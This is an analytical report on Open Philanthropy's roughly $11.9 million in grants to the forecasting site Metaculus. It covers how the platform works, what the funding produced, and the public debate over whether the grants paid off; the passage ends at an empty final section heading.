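# Open Philanthropy's grants to Metaculus and what they achieved

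## The grants, their stated reasons and the end of the forecasting fund

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Between 2019 and 2024 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $11,882,400 in five awards, nearly all of it to build and improve the site. The foundation hoped for better forecasts on artificial intelligence, pandemics and other subjects where a mistake could do great harm, for its own use and for other people working on them. People who follow forecasting disagree about whether the grants were worth the money.

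Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It technically "recommends" grants, and for most of its history it worked mainly with one donor, Good Ventures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025) on 18 November 2025, and by then it had directed more than $4 billion.

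### How Metaculus works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin launched Metaculus in 2015 with the data scientist Max Wainwright. Any logged-in user can propose a question, though staff write many of them. Moderators choose among the submissions and edit them until readers could agree, before and after the event, on what would count as a yes. In an example from Metaculus, "When will the United States collapse?" fails that test, while a question about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 passes. Much of what a funder worried about extreme risks wants to know is vague or far off, so somebody has to find a published number or a dated event to stand in for it.

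Forecasters give a single probability on a yes-or-no question and spread probability over a range of possible answers on a question about a quantity or a date. They can also forecast conditional pairs, which link two existing yes-or-no questions. For these, they estimate how likely the second question is to resolve yes if the first resolves yes, and how likely if the first resolves no. When the first question resolves, Metaculus cancels the branch that didn't happen and later scores the other one. This format is probably the closest to what a planner needs, since plans tend to depend on what follows from some event. It doesn't show cause, though, because the two probabilities can differ when a third factor drives both events.

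Metaculus then combines the individual forecasts into a single figure, the community prediction, by taking their median and giving newer forecasts more weight. Suppose five people forecast at about the same time and answer 20%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 97%. The median is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the last person went up to 99.9%, so one extreme forecast can't move the figure far. The extra weight on newer forecasts matters because someone who answered in January may never update their forecast to reflect news in June. Combining forecasts is meant to make people's separate errors partly cancel, but Metaculus concedes that this won't happen if the whole crowd leans the same way.

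Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and they follow its written criteria, which Metaculus likens to a legal contract. They can also resolve it as "Ambiguous", when nobody can establish what happened, or as "Annulled", when events overturn something the question assumed. Nobody gets a score in either case. Scores on other questions add up to a public track record. Forecasting tournaments, which Metaculus often runs with a nonprofit or a government agency, gather questions on one theme and split a prize pool according to how much each person forecast and how accurately. Forecasters don't buy or sell shares in outcomes, as they would on a prediction market, where the price serves the same purpose as the community prediction.

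### The five awards

In November 2025 the list of awards to Metaculus kept by Open Philanthropy had five entries:

| Date | Sum | Label | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | AI Forecasting Tournament | Work on forecasting the future of machine learning |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Platform Development | A better platform and services, as planning tools for the foundation, its grantees and others |
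| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Platform Development (2023) | More accurate and calibrated forecasts on subjects such as AI and pandemics; better decisions by people working on them |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Platform Development (2024) | The same, with a mention of Metaculus's track record and its services to organisations |
| Probably spring 2024 | $532,400 | Forecasting Tournaments | Tournaments comparing large language models with human forecasters |

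The three platform grants come to $11.25 million, about 95% of the total.

The 2019 award was a contract for a piece of work, and the foundation doesn't usually publish such contracts. Carl Shulman recommended it as an external investigator. External investigators aren't full-time staff, but their proposals go through the normal internal discussion, and they can't recommend money for organisations they have ties to. Open Philanthropy first filed the contract under risks from advanced AI, then moved it to forecasting when it relabelled its older grants.

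Unlike the platform money, the tournaments award came from a call for proposals on testing AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) on work with real-world consequences. Open Philanthropy counted it as spending on AI risk. The description gives no date, but spring 2024 is a reasonable guess. The same call produced a $606,600 award to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* (2024) dates to March 2024. The foundation's list also puts the Metaculus tournaments just above the platform grant of April 2024.

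Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) gives the purpose of the $5.5 million grant of 2022 as improving the "forecasting platform and service offerings". People often describe the grant as general support, which an organisation can spend on whatever it likes. In practice the difference may be small, since Metaculus is mostly a platform and some services. But the stated purpose matters for judging the grant, because it means the money should have improved the product.

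### What the foundation promised

Open Philanthropy publicly explained each platform grant in three or four sentences, and its reasons shifted a little each time. In 2022 it expected "improved tools for effective planning" for itself, its grantees and "many others", and named extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens as the areas where the tools would help. In 2023 it instead expected more accurate and better calibrated forecasts, which it said would enable people working on AI and biosecurity to make better decisions. It no longer named itself or its grantees among the users.

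The following year's text, Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024), repeats that sentence almost word for word. It adds that Metaculus has "a strong forecasting track record", without giving figures, and that it sells or supplies forecasting directly to organisations, including tournaments on topics they choose.

None of the three short public write-ups includes a measurable target, a budget or a test of success. They also omit how many years of work each grant was meant to cover. The foundation may well have had detailed private plans, but outsiders have to choose their own criteria for judging whether the grants worked.

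Some of the promises would be easy to turn into a measurable standard. Calibration, for example, means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, which anyone with the forecasts and outcomes can check. But calibration alone is a weak standard. If 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated, yet the forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, partly accounts for this. This forecaster would score 0.21, where lower is better, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. A forecaster who could tell likely events from unlikely ones would do much better than either.

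The promise of "better decisions" is harder to keep, and it is the one that would justify the spending. An accurate forecast can change nothing, because no decision-maker read it or because those who did would have done the same thing anyway. Showing a benefit would require cases in which a Metaculus forecast changed a decision, and some reason to think the new decision was better.

### A programme of its own

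For the first few years, Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team handled forecasting as a sideline at the foundation. On 19 February 2024, the foundation made forecasting an official grantmaking area. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Benjamin Tereick (2024) introduced a team of two full-time staff, himself and Javier Prieto. Tereick had joined in August 2023 to lead the work, and Prieto came from the governance team.

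The main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. The team wanted projects that would get decision-makers to use forecasting, or that would supply accurate forecasts on questions that might influence their decisions. Tereick named Metaculus among the past grantees, acknowledged not yet knowing which type was most promising, and promised regular updates as the team's thinking developed. Open Philanthropy made the $2.75 million grant about two months later.

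The announcement also went up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One reader suspected that the foundation cared more about getting good forecasts for its own grants than about spreading forecasting. Tereick (2024), in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, confirmed on 29 February that informing the foundation's own decisions "was part of the motivation for past grants", and expected it to play an important role in future ones. This fits the 2022 text, which put Open Philanthropy first among the tools' future users.

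This makes the grants harder to judge. Some of their benefit would lie in other grants that the foundation made bigger, made smaller or didn't make because of a Metaculus forecast, and outsiders have no list of those cases. The five awards equal about 0.3% of the $4 billion that the foundation had directed by late 2025, so even a small improvement in its other spending would have covered their cost. But much of that spending went to areas such as global health, where forecasts about AI and pandemics would rarely have mattered.

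In the same discussion, Tereick said forecasting was about 1% of the foundation's spending and talked about looking back in five to ten years to see whether the area had been successful, but the programme ended before then.

### The turn to AI forecasters and the closure

In its December 2025 newsletter, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, said it had opened a request for proposals on using AI to improve forecasting and decision-making. It planned to spend $8–10 million and to give most funded projects between $100,000 and $1 million for six months to two years.

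Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* begins by arguing that a program can answer many questions at once, on demand, whereas human forecasters are slow and get tired. The foundation thought that AI forecasters were close to matching the pooled forecasts of non-experts and would soon equal or beat superforecasters, the people with the best records. It based this partly on a trend: models trained with more computing power got better Brier scores. If the trend held, the best models might reach superforecaster level before 2030.

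It also explained what makes a forecast useful more clearly than any of the Metaculus write-ups did. A rise in a candidate's chances from 45% to 60% has no clear implication for what most people should do, even if the election matters a great deal. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more likely to guide somebody's action. By that standard, a site could be very accurate even if most of its questions had answers that didn't help anyone decide what to do.

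Nothing in the request suggests that Coefficient Giving had lost its regard for Metaculus. It listed Metaculus's AI benchmark among the existing tests that any new proposal for measuring accuracy would have to improve on, and thanked Metaculus's chief executive, Deger Turan, for discussions and suggestions.

The foundation took proposals until 6 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, as the programme was by then called. It would still assess the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving said that "key forecasting grants" would continue through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

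The foundation gave no public reason for closing the fund. It may have concluded that forecasting was a poor use of money, that forecasting projects should compete for funding with everything else in the fields they are supposed to help, or that AI had changed what was worth funding. The closure also affected projects other than Metaculus, so it is poor evidence about Metaculus in particular. Nuño Sempere reported in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) that a grant connected with Sempere's own forecasting newsletter would not be renewed.

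The gap before it is somewhat better evidence. Open Philanthropy made platform grants in May 2022, April 2023 and April 2024, each smaller than the last. By November 2025 its grants list showed no fourth, although its forecasting programme was still running and was about to offer millions of dollars for new projects. The foundation may have turned Metaculus down, Metaculus may not have asked, or the 2024 grant may have been meant to last several years. There is no way to tell which without a stated grant period.

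The foundation does not appear to have published an evaluation of any of the five awards, but it may have the material for one. Tereick noted at the launch that its grantmakers have often written down predictions about the main outcomes of the grants they approve. If anyone did that for Metaculus in 2022, those predictions would be the closest thing to the missing test of success, and most of them should be ready to score by now.

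## What Metaculus did with the money, and the case that it was worth funding

Neither the foundation nor Metaculus appears to have published an account of how Metaculus spent the grants. The closest is a year-end letter for 2022, in which Gaia Dempsey, then Metaculus's chief executive, called the $5.5 million "core funding" to expand the company's work. This supports the common view that the money was general support in practice. Most of what Metaculus built afterwards can be linked to the grants only by timing. Other funders and clients were supporting some of the same work, and Metaculus is a company, so it doesn't file the public tax returns that a US charity would. The clearest exception is the smaller award for tournaments between language models and humans, because Metaculus launched such tournaments soon afterwards.

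### The expansion of 2022 and 2023

Metaculus announced the grant on 28 July 2022, in a post titled *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good* (2022). By September it had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to stated public purposes. Its purposes are to support the forecasting community, inform people who serve the public good, and give the public access to forecasts. Metaculus said it wanted a legal form that suited its work, which was already mostly with nonprofits, public agencies and academics. It promised to report every year on how it was serving these purposes. Dempsey's letter reports on much of this for 2022, but it lists projects and partners without breaking down the spending.

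Metaculus also chose to focus on biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI, because its new mission was to help people with the world's "most important and complex challenges". Most of the new money probably went on salaries, since the company doubled its staff during 2022 and built teams for leadership, AI forecasting, engineering and design. Its 13 new tournaments that year offered $77,500 in prizes, so prizes used at most about 1.4% of the grant.

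The AI team was the most ambitious part of the plan. Lawrence Phillips, who had been a machine learning engineer at the company, was to lead it, hire two analysts and another engineer, and publish a detailed roadmap. Metaculus said in a job advertisement that it planned to combine crowd forecasts with quantitative models to predict the course of AI across "an enormous set of questions", then take the results to researchers and decision-makers.

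One early project fell into two of the focus areas. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, announced it in September 2022 in *IST to Partner with Metaculus on Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022). Nuclear policy specialists briefed Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, who have strong records and are paid to forecast and explain their reasoning. The Pros then gave probabilities on nuclear use, tension between the United States and China, and the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Metaculus had recruited more than 30 candidates for the Pro team in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February, so this part of the expansion probably began before the grant.

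Engineers rewrote nearly the whole site in 2022 to prepare for features planned for 2023. Many of those features arrived, and Christian Williams of Metaculus announced new forecast scores, a new leaderboard, medals, multiple-choice questions, custom notifications and a way for users to submit their own conditional pairs. This is roughly what a grant for "platform development" should buy. Most of this work helped people who already forecast more than it helped health officials or grantmakers trying to use the forecasts.

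### A new chief executive and another rewrite

In June 2024 Deger Turan, who had replaced Dempsey, announced that Metaculus would make its code open source (Turan 2024). The company had held back because it worried about security and thought forecasters might use the code to game the scoring. By then the new scoring system had run for some time without trouble, and Turan judged that the benefits of outside help and greater trust outweighed the remaining risk. Metaculus might still keep some products closed and sell them to businesses, because Turan thought earning revenue was part of making forecasting useful.

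The company then rewrote the site again. Chevalier, who works on the Metaculus product, said it did so because the site dated from 2016 and its code was old. That is hard to reconcile with Dempsey's report that Metaculus had rewritten nearly all of it in 2022, though the first rewrite may have kept the old structure. Metaculus also said it wanted code that outside contributors could build on more easily, which is a better reason for starting again so soon. Still, some of the engineering paid for in 2022 must have gone into work that the company replaced two years later.

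Making Metaculus's code open source has had modest results so far. A commenter from QURI, a group that makes estimation tools, predicted that the code would be too monolithic for others to run themselves. In early 2025, Metaculus (2025) reported that a third of its code contributors came from outside the company and that a dozen organisations had copied the code. Copying takes a few clicks, so the copies are evidence of interest more than use.

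Chevalier also acknowledged problems the site hadn't solved. Newcomers don't know what to do with a 75% forecast, Chevalier wrote, and nobody knows the best way to get from forecasts to smarter decisions. Chevalier added that a question is only worth asking if a definite answer would "actually change anyone's mind". The piece came more than two years after a grant meant to provide tools for planning. Metaculus deserves credit for saying this publicly, but it suggests that the first round of features had mostly addressed a different problem.

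Metaculus carried out some of the experiments Chevalier proposed. It built indexes, which combine several precise questions into a single number for a subject too vague to forecast directly. Each question has a weight and a direction, which determine how much a higher probability raises or lowers the index. The first index tracked how ready the world is for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In 2025 Metaculus added one on the spread of AI through society and another on threats to US democracy. It also asked forecasters what would happen under each possible winner of the 2024 US presidential election, and the chances they gave of Russian gains in Ukraine differed greatly between the candidates. Chevalier acknowledged that such comparisons, like conditional pairs, may not show causation.

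There seems to be no public account of what became of Phillips's AI team or its roadmap. Metaculus kept asking people about AI, for example in a tournament on Chinese AI chips for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and in a project with 30 economists and AI policy experts. From July 2024, however, its most visible AI work was a series of tournaments testing how well AI programs, or bots, could forecast, which was a different aim from the 2022 plan to forecast AI. Metaculus offered $120,000 in prizes for the first series. If that came out of the $532,400 tournaments award, prizes took less than a quarter of it, and much of the rest probably paid for staff and Pro Forecasters.

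### Who used the forecasts

The case for the grants depends more on whether the officials responsible for a subject read Metaculus's forecasts and acted differently because of them than on how many forecasts it published.

Metaculus's best-known work for a government was for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on the 2024–25 respiratory season. In August 2024, the CDC published an outlook for the season to help hospitals and health officials prepare. In its review of the year, Metaculus pointed out that the outlook included aggregate probabilities for the first time, then immediately described its own tournament and the eight Pro Forecasters who sent the CDC regular forecasts. A reader could easily conclude that the published probabilities came from Metaculus forecasters.

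The forecasts came from 19 specialists in epidemiology, disease modelling and related fields, according to the CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2024). Metaculus helped design the questionnaire and the procedure. The experts answered, discussed their disagreements at a workshop run by the CDC and Metaculus, and could then change their answers. They gave a 54% chance that the combined peak of hospitalisations from COVID-19, flu and RSV (another common respiratory virus) would be within 20% of the previous season's, a 28% chance that it would be lower and an 18% chance that it would be higher. The CDC published these figures and used the experts' answers in its own models. The American Hospital Association also reported the result to hospitals in *CDC expects similar or lower number of hospitalizations in respiratory disease season* (2024).

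The likeliest scenario came true. The CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reported a combined peak of 19.3 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, against 21 the season before. But the experts had expected a flu peak similar to or lower than the last one, and flu turned out to be severe for the first time since 2017–18. The total stayed close to the previous year's because COVID-19 and RSV were milder. The forecast would have been a poor guide for a hospital planning for flu in particular. The CDC judged that the scenarios had given decision-makers useful ranges, but it did not mention Metaculus or any decision that had changed.

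The Pro Forecasters worked on a separate public series that ran alongside the outlook. Metaculus sent their forecasts and reasons to the CDC in monthly reports, with updates on threats such as bird flu and measles. The crowd around them was small, with only 26 people forecasting on the question about peak hospital admissions that Metaculus's Ryan Beck (2024) wrote for the series. The National Science Foundation, a US government funder of research, also supported the series (Metaculus, *Respiratory Outlook 2024/25*, 2024), so Open Philanthropy's money, which may have kept the site and its staff in place, wasn't the only funding for this work.

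A national agency published the answers to the expert questionnaire and used them in its modelling. The agency also received the Pro Forecasters' reports. Neither the questionnaire nor the reports had a documented effect on what a hospital or health department did.

The Virginia Department of Health is a better example of officials using the crowd's own forecasts. It worked with Metaculus and the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute on a COVID-19 tournament called Keep Virginia Safe. According to the posts by christian, the department brought the forecasts into its planning sessions and shared them with local health staff, epidemiologists across the state and the governor's office. Justin Crow of the department thanked the forecasters and told them their work had made Virginia "better able to navigate the Delta and Omicron waves".

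This is the strongest statement of benefit from any official, but it comes from a thank-you message to prize winners, passed on by the company, and Crow didn't name a decision that the forecasts influenced. A bigger problem for crediting the grants is that the Delta and Omicron waves had mostly passed by the May 2022 award. Virginia's experience is therefore a good reason to have made the grant, but it can't be a result of it. A second tournament followed, with $20,000 in prizes, and Metaculus reported that it too was providing useful information. Virginia's officials clearly read the forecasts and may well have acted on them.

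The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates used Metaculus to look for good forecasters. The $25,000 contest they ran together drew more than 17,000 registrations from over 100 countries in 2025, more than ten times as many as the year before. Far fewer people seem to have taken part. Metaculus later reported 3,348 participants, who made 161,020 predictions on 46 questions.

According to Metaculus, the first contest, in 2024, led to "multiple job offers for top performers", and some top competitors have since moved into professional roles. Metaculus gave no numbers for either. The job offers are probably the best-documented example of decisions that changed because of Metaculus, since Bridgewater was looking for people whose credentials wouldn't have brought them to its attention. But Bridgewater used the contest to find good forecasters rather than for the forecasts themselves, and the benefit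 went to the hedge fund and its recruits. The contest would further the foundation's aims only indirectly, for example if some of the thousands of newcomers stayed to forecast on AI or pandemics.

Researchers have also used the forecasts. In the 2023–24 flu season, Thomas McAndrew's group at Lehigh University collected weekly predictions for ten states and used them to train a model for all fifty. When mpox cases appeared in several countries in May 2022, Metaculus organised forecasts while data were still sparse, and published the resulting paper with McAndrew in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues at the London School of Economics came closest to testing what the foundation cared about. They showed a report built from Metaculus forecasts to two groups of decision-makers, who then made forecasts on related questions. Schoenegger was still analysing the results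 when Metaculus announced the winners of the tournament that supplied the data.

None of these cases includes a documented decision about AI or pandemics that changed because of a forecast the grants paid for. A more persuasive argument for the grants is that they funded infrastructure many organizations could share. The Pro Forecasters are useful to the CDC because Metaculus has years of scores showing who is accurate, and building that record takes thousands of resolved questions that no single client would pay for. The National Science Foundation can fund a series on respiratory disease, and Bridgewater can run a contest, without first building a site. A hedge fund also has little reason to pay for free public forecasts about nuclear war. On this view, a foundation had to pay for the shared infrastructure, and it deserves some credit for every project that used it.

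How much credit the grants deserve depends on what Metaculus would have been without them. It would probably have survived in some form, since it passed a million predictions within months of the first large grant and already had Virginia as a partner. But it would have been much smaller. With income from prize sponsorships and small contracts, Metaculus would have struggled to double its staff in a year, write a site that others can copy and take on several government and research partners at once. This is a reasonable argument for giving the platform some funding, but it doesn't show whether $11.25 million was the right amount.

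### Metaculus in 2026

Metaculus hosted tournaments in 2026 both before and after the Forecasting Fund closed. In January the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose 2025 contest had 2,975 participants, ran another on the site with $10,000 in prizes. This time bots could enter (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, 2026). In February Metaculus combined its bot tournaments and a leaderboard of AI models under the name FutureEval, and in May it announced another tournament for the summer. In the autumn it was running a general tournament with a $5,000 prize pool, to which it would add $2,500 if the community prediction beat the Spanish journalist Kiko Llaneras.

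The respiratory reports also continued, now with five Pro Forecasters and still with support from the National Science Foundation. Each gives officials a few short pages with a median, a range and brief reasons for each disease. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025) gave a median forecast of 721 US measles cases in 2026. It put the chance of more than 2,000 cases at 8%, and the chance of more than 5,000 also at 8%, so at least one of those figures was probably a mistake. By mid-March there had already been 1,281 cases and the median had risen to 5,326. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update March 2026* (2026) used only the Pros' forecasts for measles and for the size of the COVID-19 peak, because the community's forecasts contained errors. An official who read every update would have seen the outlook worsen, but one who had planned from the October median would have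 been badly underprepared.

Metaculus now sells much of what it built. Organisations can commission a tournament, hire Pro Forecasters, or rent a private copy of the site by the month or year. Metaculus will install that copy on the client's own computers. The company already had private forecasting spaces in 2022, but it now presents them as a standard product. It also offers to test clients' language models and forecasting bots. In October 2025 Metaculus was hiring for product and consulting roles, which suggests it expected this side of the business to grow. That month it launched a policy forecasting contest with the research organisation RAND.

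Grants are also still part of Metaculus's plans. In 2025 it was inviting nonprofits to apply for funding jointly with it, and its support from the National Science Foundation is public. Coefficient Giving might still pay for some of Metaculus's work through its other funds, but its notice of the closure named no recipients. Metaculus doesn't appear to have published its prices or earned revenue, so outsiders can't tell what share of its costs clients cover.

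## The case that the grants returned too little, and the replies

Almost everyone who has argued publicly about these grants has a stake in forecasting. Many of the critics are accomplished forecasters, and many of the defenders work for organisations that depend on forecasting grants. They argued mainly in February 2024, when Tereick announced the grant programme, and in April 2026, a few weeks after it closed.

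### Little to show for the money

Eli Lifland, who was affiliated with the forecasting group Samotsvety and with Sage, which has run several forecasting projects, made the most direct criticism of Metaculus in the 2024 discussion. Lifland found both Metaculus and INFER, another platform the foundation had funded, underwhelming in publicly observable impact per dollar, including how useful the forecasts were to important decision-makers, how active the users were, and how well they explained their reasoning. Lifland allowed that the platforms might have had some private influence, but doubted that it was enough to make up for the shortfall.

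Lifland thought most of the foundation's forecasting grants were worth much less than its AI safety grants, partly because Lifland expected superintelligent AI to arrive, probably by the late 2030s. Someone who expects it later, or who has less faith in safety research, would need less from Metaculus to consider its grants worthwhile. Lifland also weighed the forecasters' time against the benefits. In hindsight, Lifland had spent more time on Metaculus, and then on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, than seemed worthwhile, though some of those hours may otherwise have gone to social media.

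The founder of QURI, which has also received money from the foundation, defended the platforms by comparing forecasting to accounting. An organisation's accounts rarely lead to one big decision, but they help steer it in a better direction. If forecasting works the same way, looking for famous decisions that a forecast changed would miss most of the benefit. It's a fair point, but organisations routinely consult their accounts, and there is little sign that many do the same with Metaculus. The founder also conceded that a lot of what is on Metaculus isn't useful at all.

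Another participant thought much of the dispute came from confusing forecasting for officials with running a public forecasting site. Officials often need answers to dull questions that they can't ask in public, while a public site has to interest its volunteers. If that's right, a better public site would mostly help officials indirectly, by showing which forecasters are worth hiring.

### What clients will pay for

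One critic of the new programme asked how much Metaculus earned from clients rather than grants. Another commenter argued that thousands of organisations need information about the future to survive, so the best test of forecasts is whether those organisations will pay for them. The first critic agreed, and thought that anyone who found forecasts useful should be willing to pay consultants' rates. An official told that Putin has a 26% chance of losing power within two years may just ask "so what?", because the figure doesn't show what would happen to Russia or Ukraine afterwards.

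A Metaculus employee didn't see why an organisation needed commercial clients, except perhaps AI companies, to reduce extreme risks. Another reply was that failing to sell forecasts is only weak evidence against them, because an executive who makes a bad prediction suffers all the embarrassment but gets only a small part of the gain if good predictions raise the share price. The critics answered that this doesn't explain why the owners, who would get most of the gain, aren't paying for forecasts either.

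Good forecasts can make money for people who can act on them alone. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, described meeting a founder whose AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A trader doesn't have to persuade a committee and keeps the whole profit. A health department that prepares well for an epidemic can't charge the people who stayed healthy, and anyone can read Metaculus's public forecasts for free. Low revenue from public forecasts would therefore be weak evidence about their value.

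Revenue is a better test of Metaculus' private work, which, according to its *Work With Us*, includes tournaments for bots. Clients can't get this work for free, so repeat purchases would be good evidence that it helps them. Useful figures would be how much clients pay from their own budgets and how many come back. Some of the nonprofit and academic partners may have been spending grant money, in which case their fees wouldn't be fully independent of philanthropy.

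One firm, Bridgewater, has clearly come back. It sponsored a third contest in 2026, with a $30,000 prize pool and possible jobs or internships for the best forecasters. It evidently values the contest, though mainly as a way to find recruits.

Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, also judged usefulness by demand in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). He wrote that Metaculus had produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". Potential users hadn't taken up its conditional questions either. Schwarz was in a good position to know, but he now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and would benefit if customers lost interest in human crowds.

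According to the same essay, Schwarz benefited personally from Metaculus, learning about COVID-19 there in February 2020 and cancelling a trip that would have left Schwarz stranded abroad. The essay also shows how hard it is to create institutional demand for health forecasts. Kalshi offered weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccination in 2021, but they attracted little trading, and no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted them. Metaculus did better, since the CDC and Virginia's health department at least received its forecasts.

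### Hits-based giving and confidential successes

Marcus Abramovitch attacked forecasting funding more broadly in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on prediction markets. Abramovitch argued that this success was a reason to want forecasting to matter, whereas people with forecasting jobs had a financial reason to overrate it.

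The main argument concerned hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. Abramovitch accepted that the early forecasting grants might have been sensible bets of this kind, but argued that a funder who gives this way has to look for the large successes and stop when they don't appear. Funders of other causes could point to hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria. Abramovitch knew of no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something that mattered, and suspected that funders kept paying because forecasting had become part of their culture.

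Abramovitch estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. That figure covers the whole field, including research institutes, software and several other platforms, and the five awards to Metaculus would be about 12% of it. The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. One opponent estimated that budgets for AI and the long-term future supplied perhaps $10 million a year, while Abramovitch thought total spending was closer to $25 million. Abramovitch also wrote that Metaculus was still receiving millions of dollars a year. If so, the money didn't come from new platform grants by Open Philanthropy, whose list showed none after April 2024.

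The same opponent objected to the comparison with hens and malaria because most forecasting money came from funders worried about AI and other long-term risks, who would otherwise have spent it on similar work, where successes are also hard to count. That makes the missing list of successes less damning, but the foundation still had an obligation to stop funding at some point. This obligation was stronger for the later grants, since by April 2024 the foundation had almost two years of results to look at, whereas in May 2022 it was betting on what Metaculus might become with much more money.

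Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gave the fullest reply. FRI studies forecasting methods and collects forecasts from experts, and it too has received large grants. He said that much of its influence was confidential. FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and had advised senior US national security officials. It shared the details with its funders but could publish few of them. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and research bodies such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread thinly over many readers.

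One of Rosenberg's examples is public. Forecasters in an FRI tournament predicted that AI would soon get nearly perfect scores on most existing tests of its abilities. This helped persuade Coefficient Giving to ask for proposals for better tests that it could fund, and it cited the tournament in its public request.

But that forecast and the confidential cases came from FRI, so they aren't evidence about Metaculus. Parts of Rosenberg's defence even count against forecasting platforms. Rosenberg argued that policymakers want forecasts from recognised experts, which ordinary platforms don't usually supply, and that government reports can't easily cite a crowd. The CDC's choice of specialists for its published outlook fits this view. Metaculus helped to run that exercise, so it can do the kind of work Rosenberg recommends, but a grant to improve a public website is an indirect way to pay for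 that work.

The comparison with research bodies fits Metaculus better, since it also gives its forecasts away. Metaculus may have had confidential successes too. It has offered private forecasting spaces since at least 2022, and Tereick confirmed that the foundation wanted forecasts for its own decisions. How much this should reassure an outsider depends on how often successes stay hidden. If a grant started with a 10% chance of being a large hit, and 60% of hits become public within four years, then four years without a visible hit lower the chance to about 4%. If only 20% become public, the chance falls to about 8%. Confidentiality weakens Abramovitch's argument, but the lack of visible hits still counts against the grant. Most of Metaculus's work is public, so the 60% assumption probably fits it better than it fits FRI.

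Two other objections to Rosenberg also apply to Metaculus. One critic noticed that nearly all the examples were about AI and concluded that forecasting should compete with the rest of AI safety for money, which is a harder test. Coefficient Giving had already moved some way towards this when it closed the Forecasting Fund and left forecasting grants to its other funds. Another critic thought FRI's forecasters had badly underestimated the risk of human extinction, and that their advice might have made the AI companies' policies worse. Whether or not that's true, a forecast can change a decision for the worse.

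### Accurate forecasts that nobody uses

Adam Siegel agreed with Abramovitch that better decisions were hard to find, but gave a different explanation. Siegel founded two companies that run forecasting systems for organisations, Inkling Markets in 2006 and Cultivate Labs in 2014, and the second has worked on projects that effective altruists funded. The two firms had worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. Siegel said that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, and never because the forecasts were inaccurate or the software was poor.

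Siegel blamed politics and incentives inside the organisations. A manager who accepts a forecast that a product will launch late may have to admit a mistake or give up some control over the decision. Managers therefore used forecasts that supported their plans and ignored the rest, even when the forecasts were very accurate.

Siegel's clients had paid for forecasting and then failed to use it, so revenue from clients wouldn't by itself prove that Metaculus was improving decisions. Siegel's account also supports the view that organisations can turn down forecasts that would have helped them.

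Siegel's account calls for some caution, though, because it describes clients of Siegel's own companies, and a supplier would naturally rather blame the customer's culture than the product. Low participation can also mean that employees had good reason to think the questions weren't worth their time. And Siegel wanted funders to pay for getting forecasts into real decisions, which is close to the work Siegel's team has recently moved into.

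Siegel denied that the foundation had wasted its money, arguing that an $8 million grant buys less than it seems to. Just getting a meeting with the right federal officials can require having former senior officials on staff, and contracts take months or fall through. Siegel almost certainly meant a grant to the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms* lists it as $7,993,780, made in September 2021 for two platforms to help answer policymakers' questions. The defence would apply to Metaculus only where it was trying to win over agencies in the same way.

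If Siegel is right about why forecasts go unused, the Metaculus grants look worse, even though forecasting itself looks better. The foundation mostly paid for a better platform, and Siegel thought funders had already spent too much on platforms, tournaments and accuracy. In Siegel's view, funders should have looked for leaders willing to commit in advance to what they would do if a probability passed a certain level, and studied the few organisations that had made forecasts part of their decisions.

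Sempere had reached a similar view in the newsletter *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), calling it the "Cassandra problem" after the prophet nobody believed. Sempere also complained that forecasting projects waited months for grants and that grantmakers hadn't really published a strategy. These complaints put some of the responsibility on the foundation. If it wanted Metaculus to concentrate on decisions, it could have made that a condition of the second or third grant, though it may have done so privately.

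### Finding talented people

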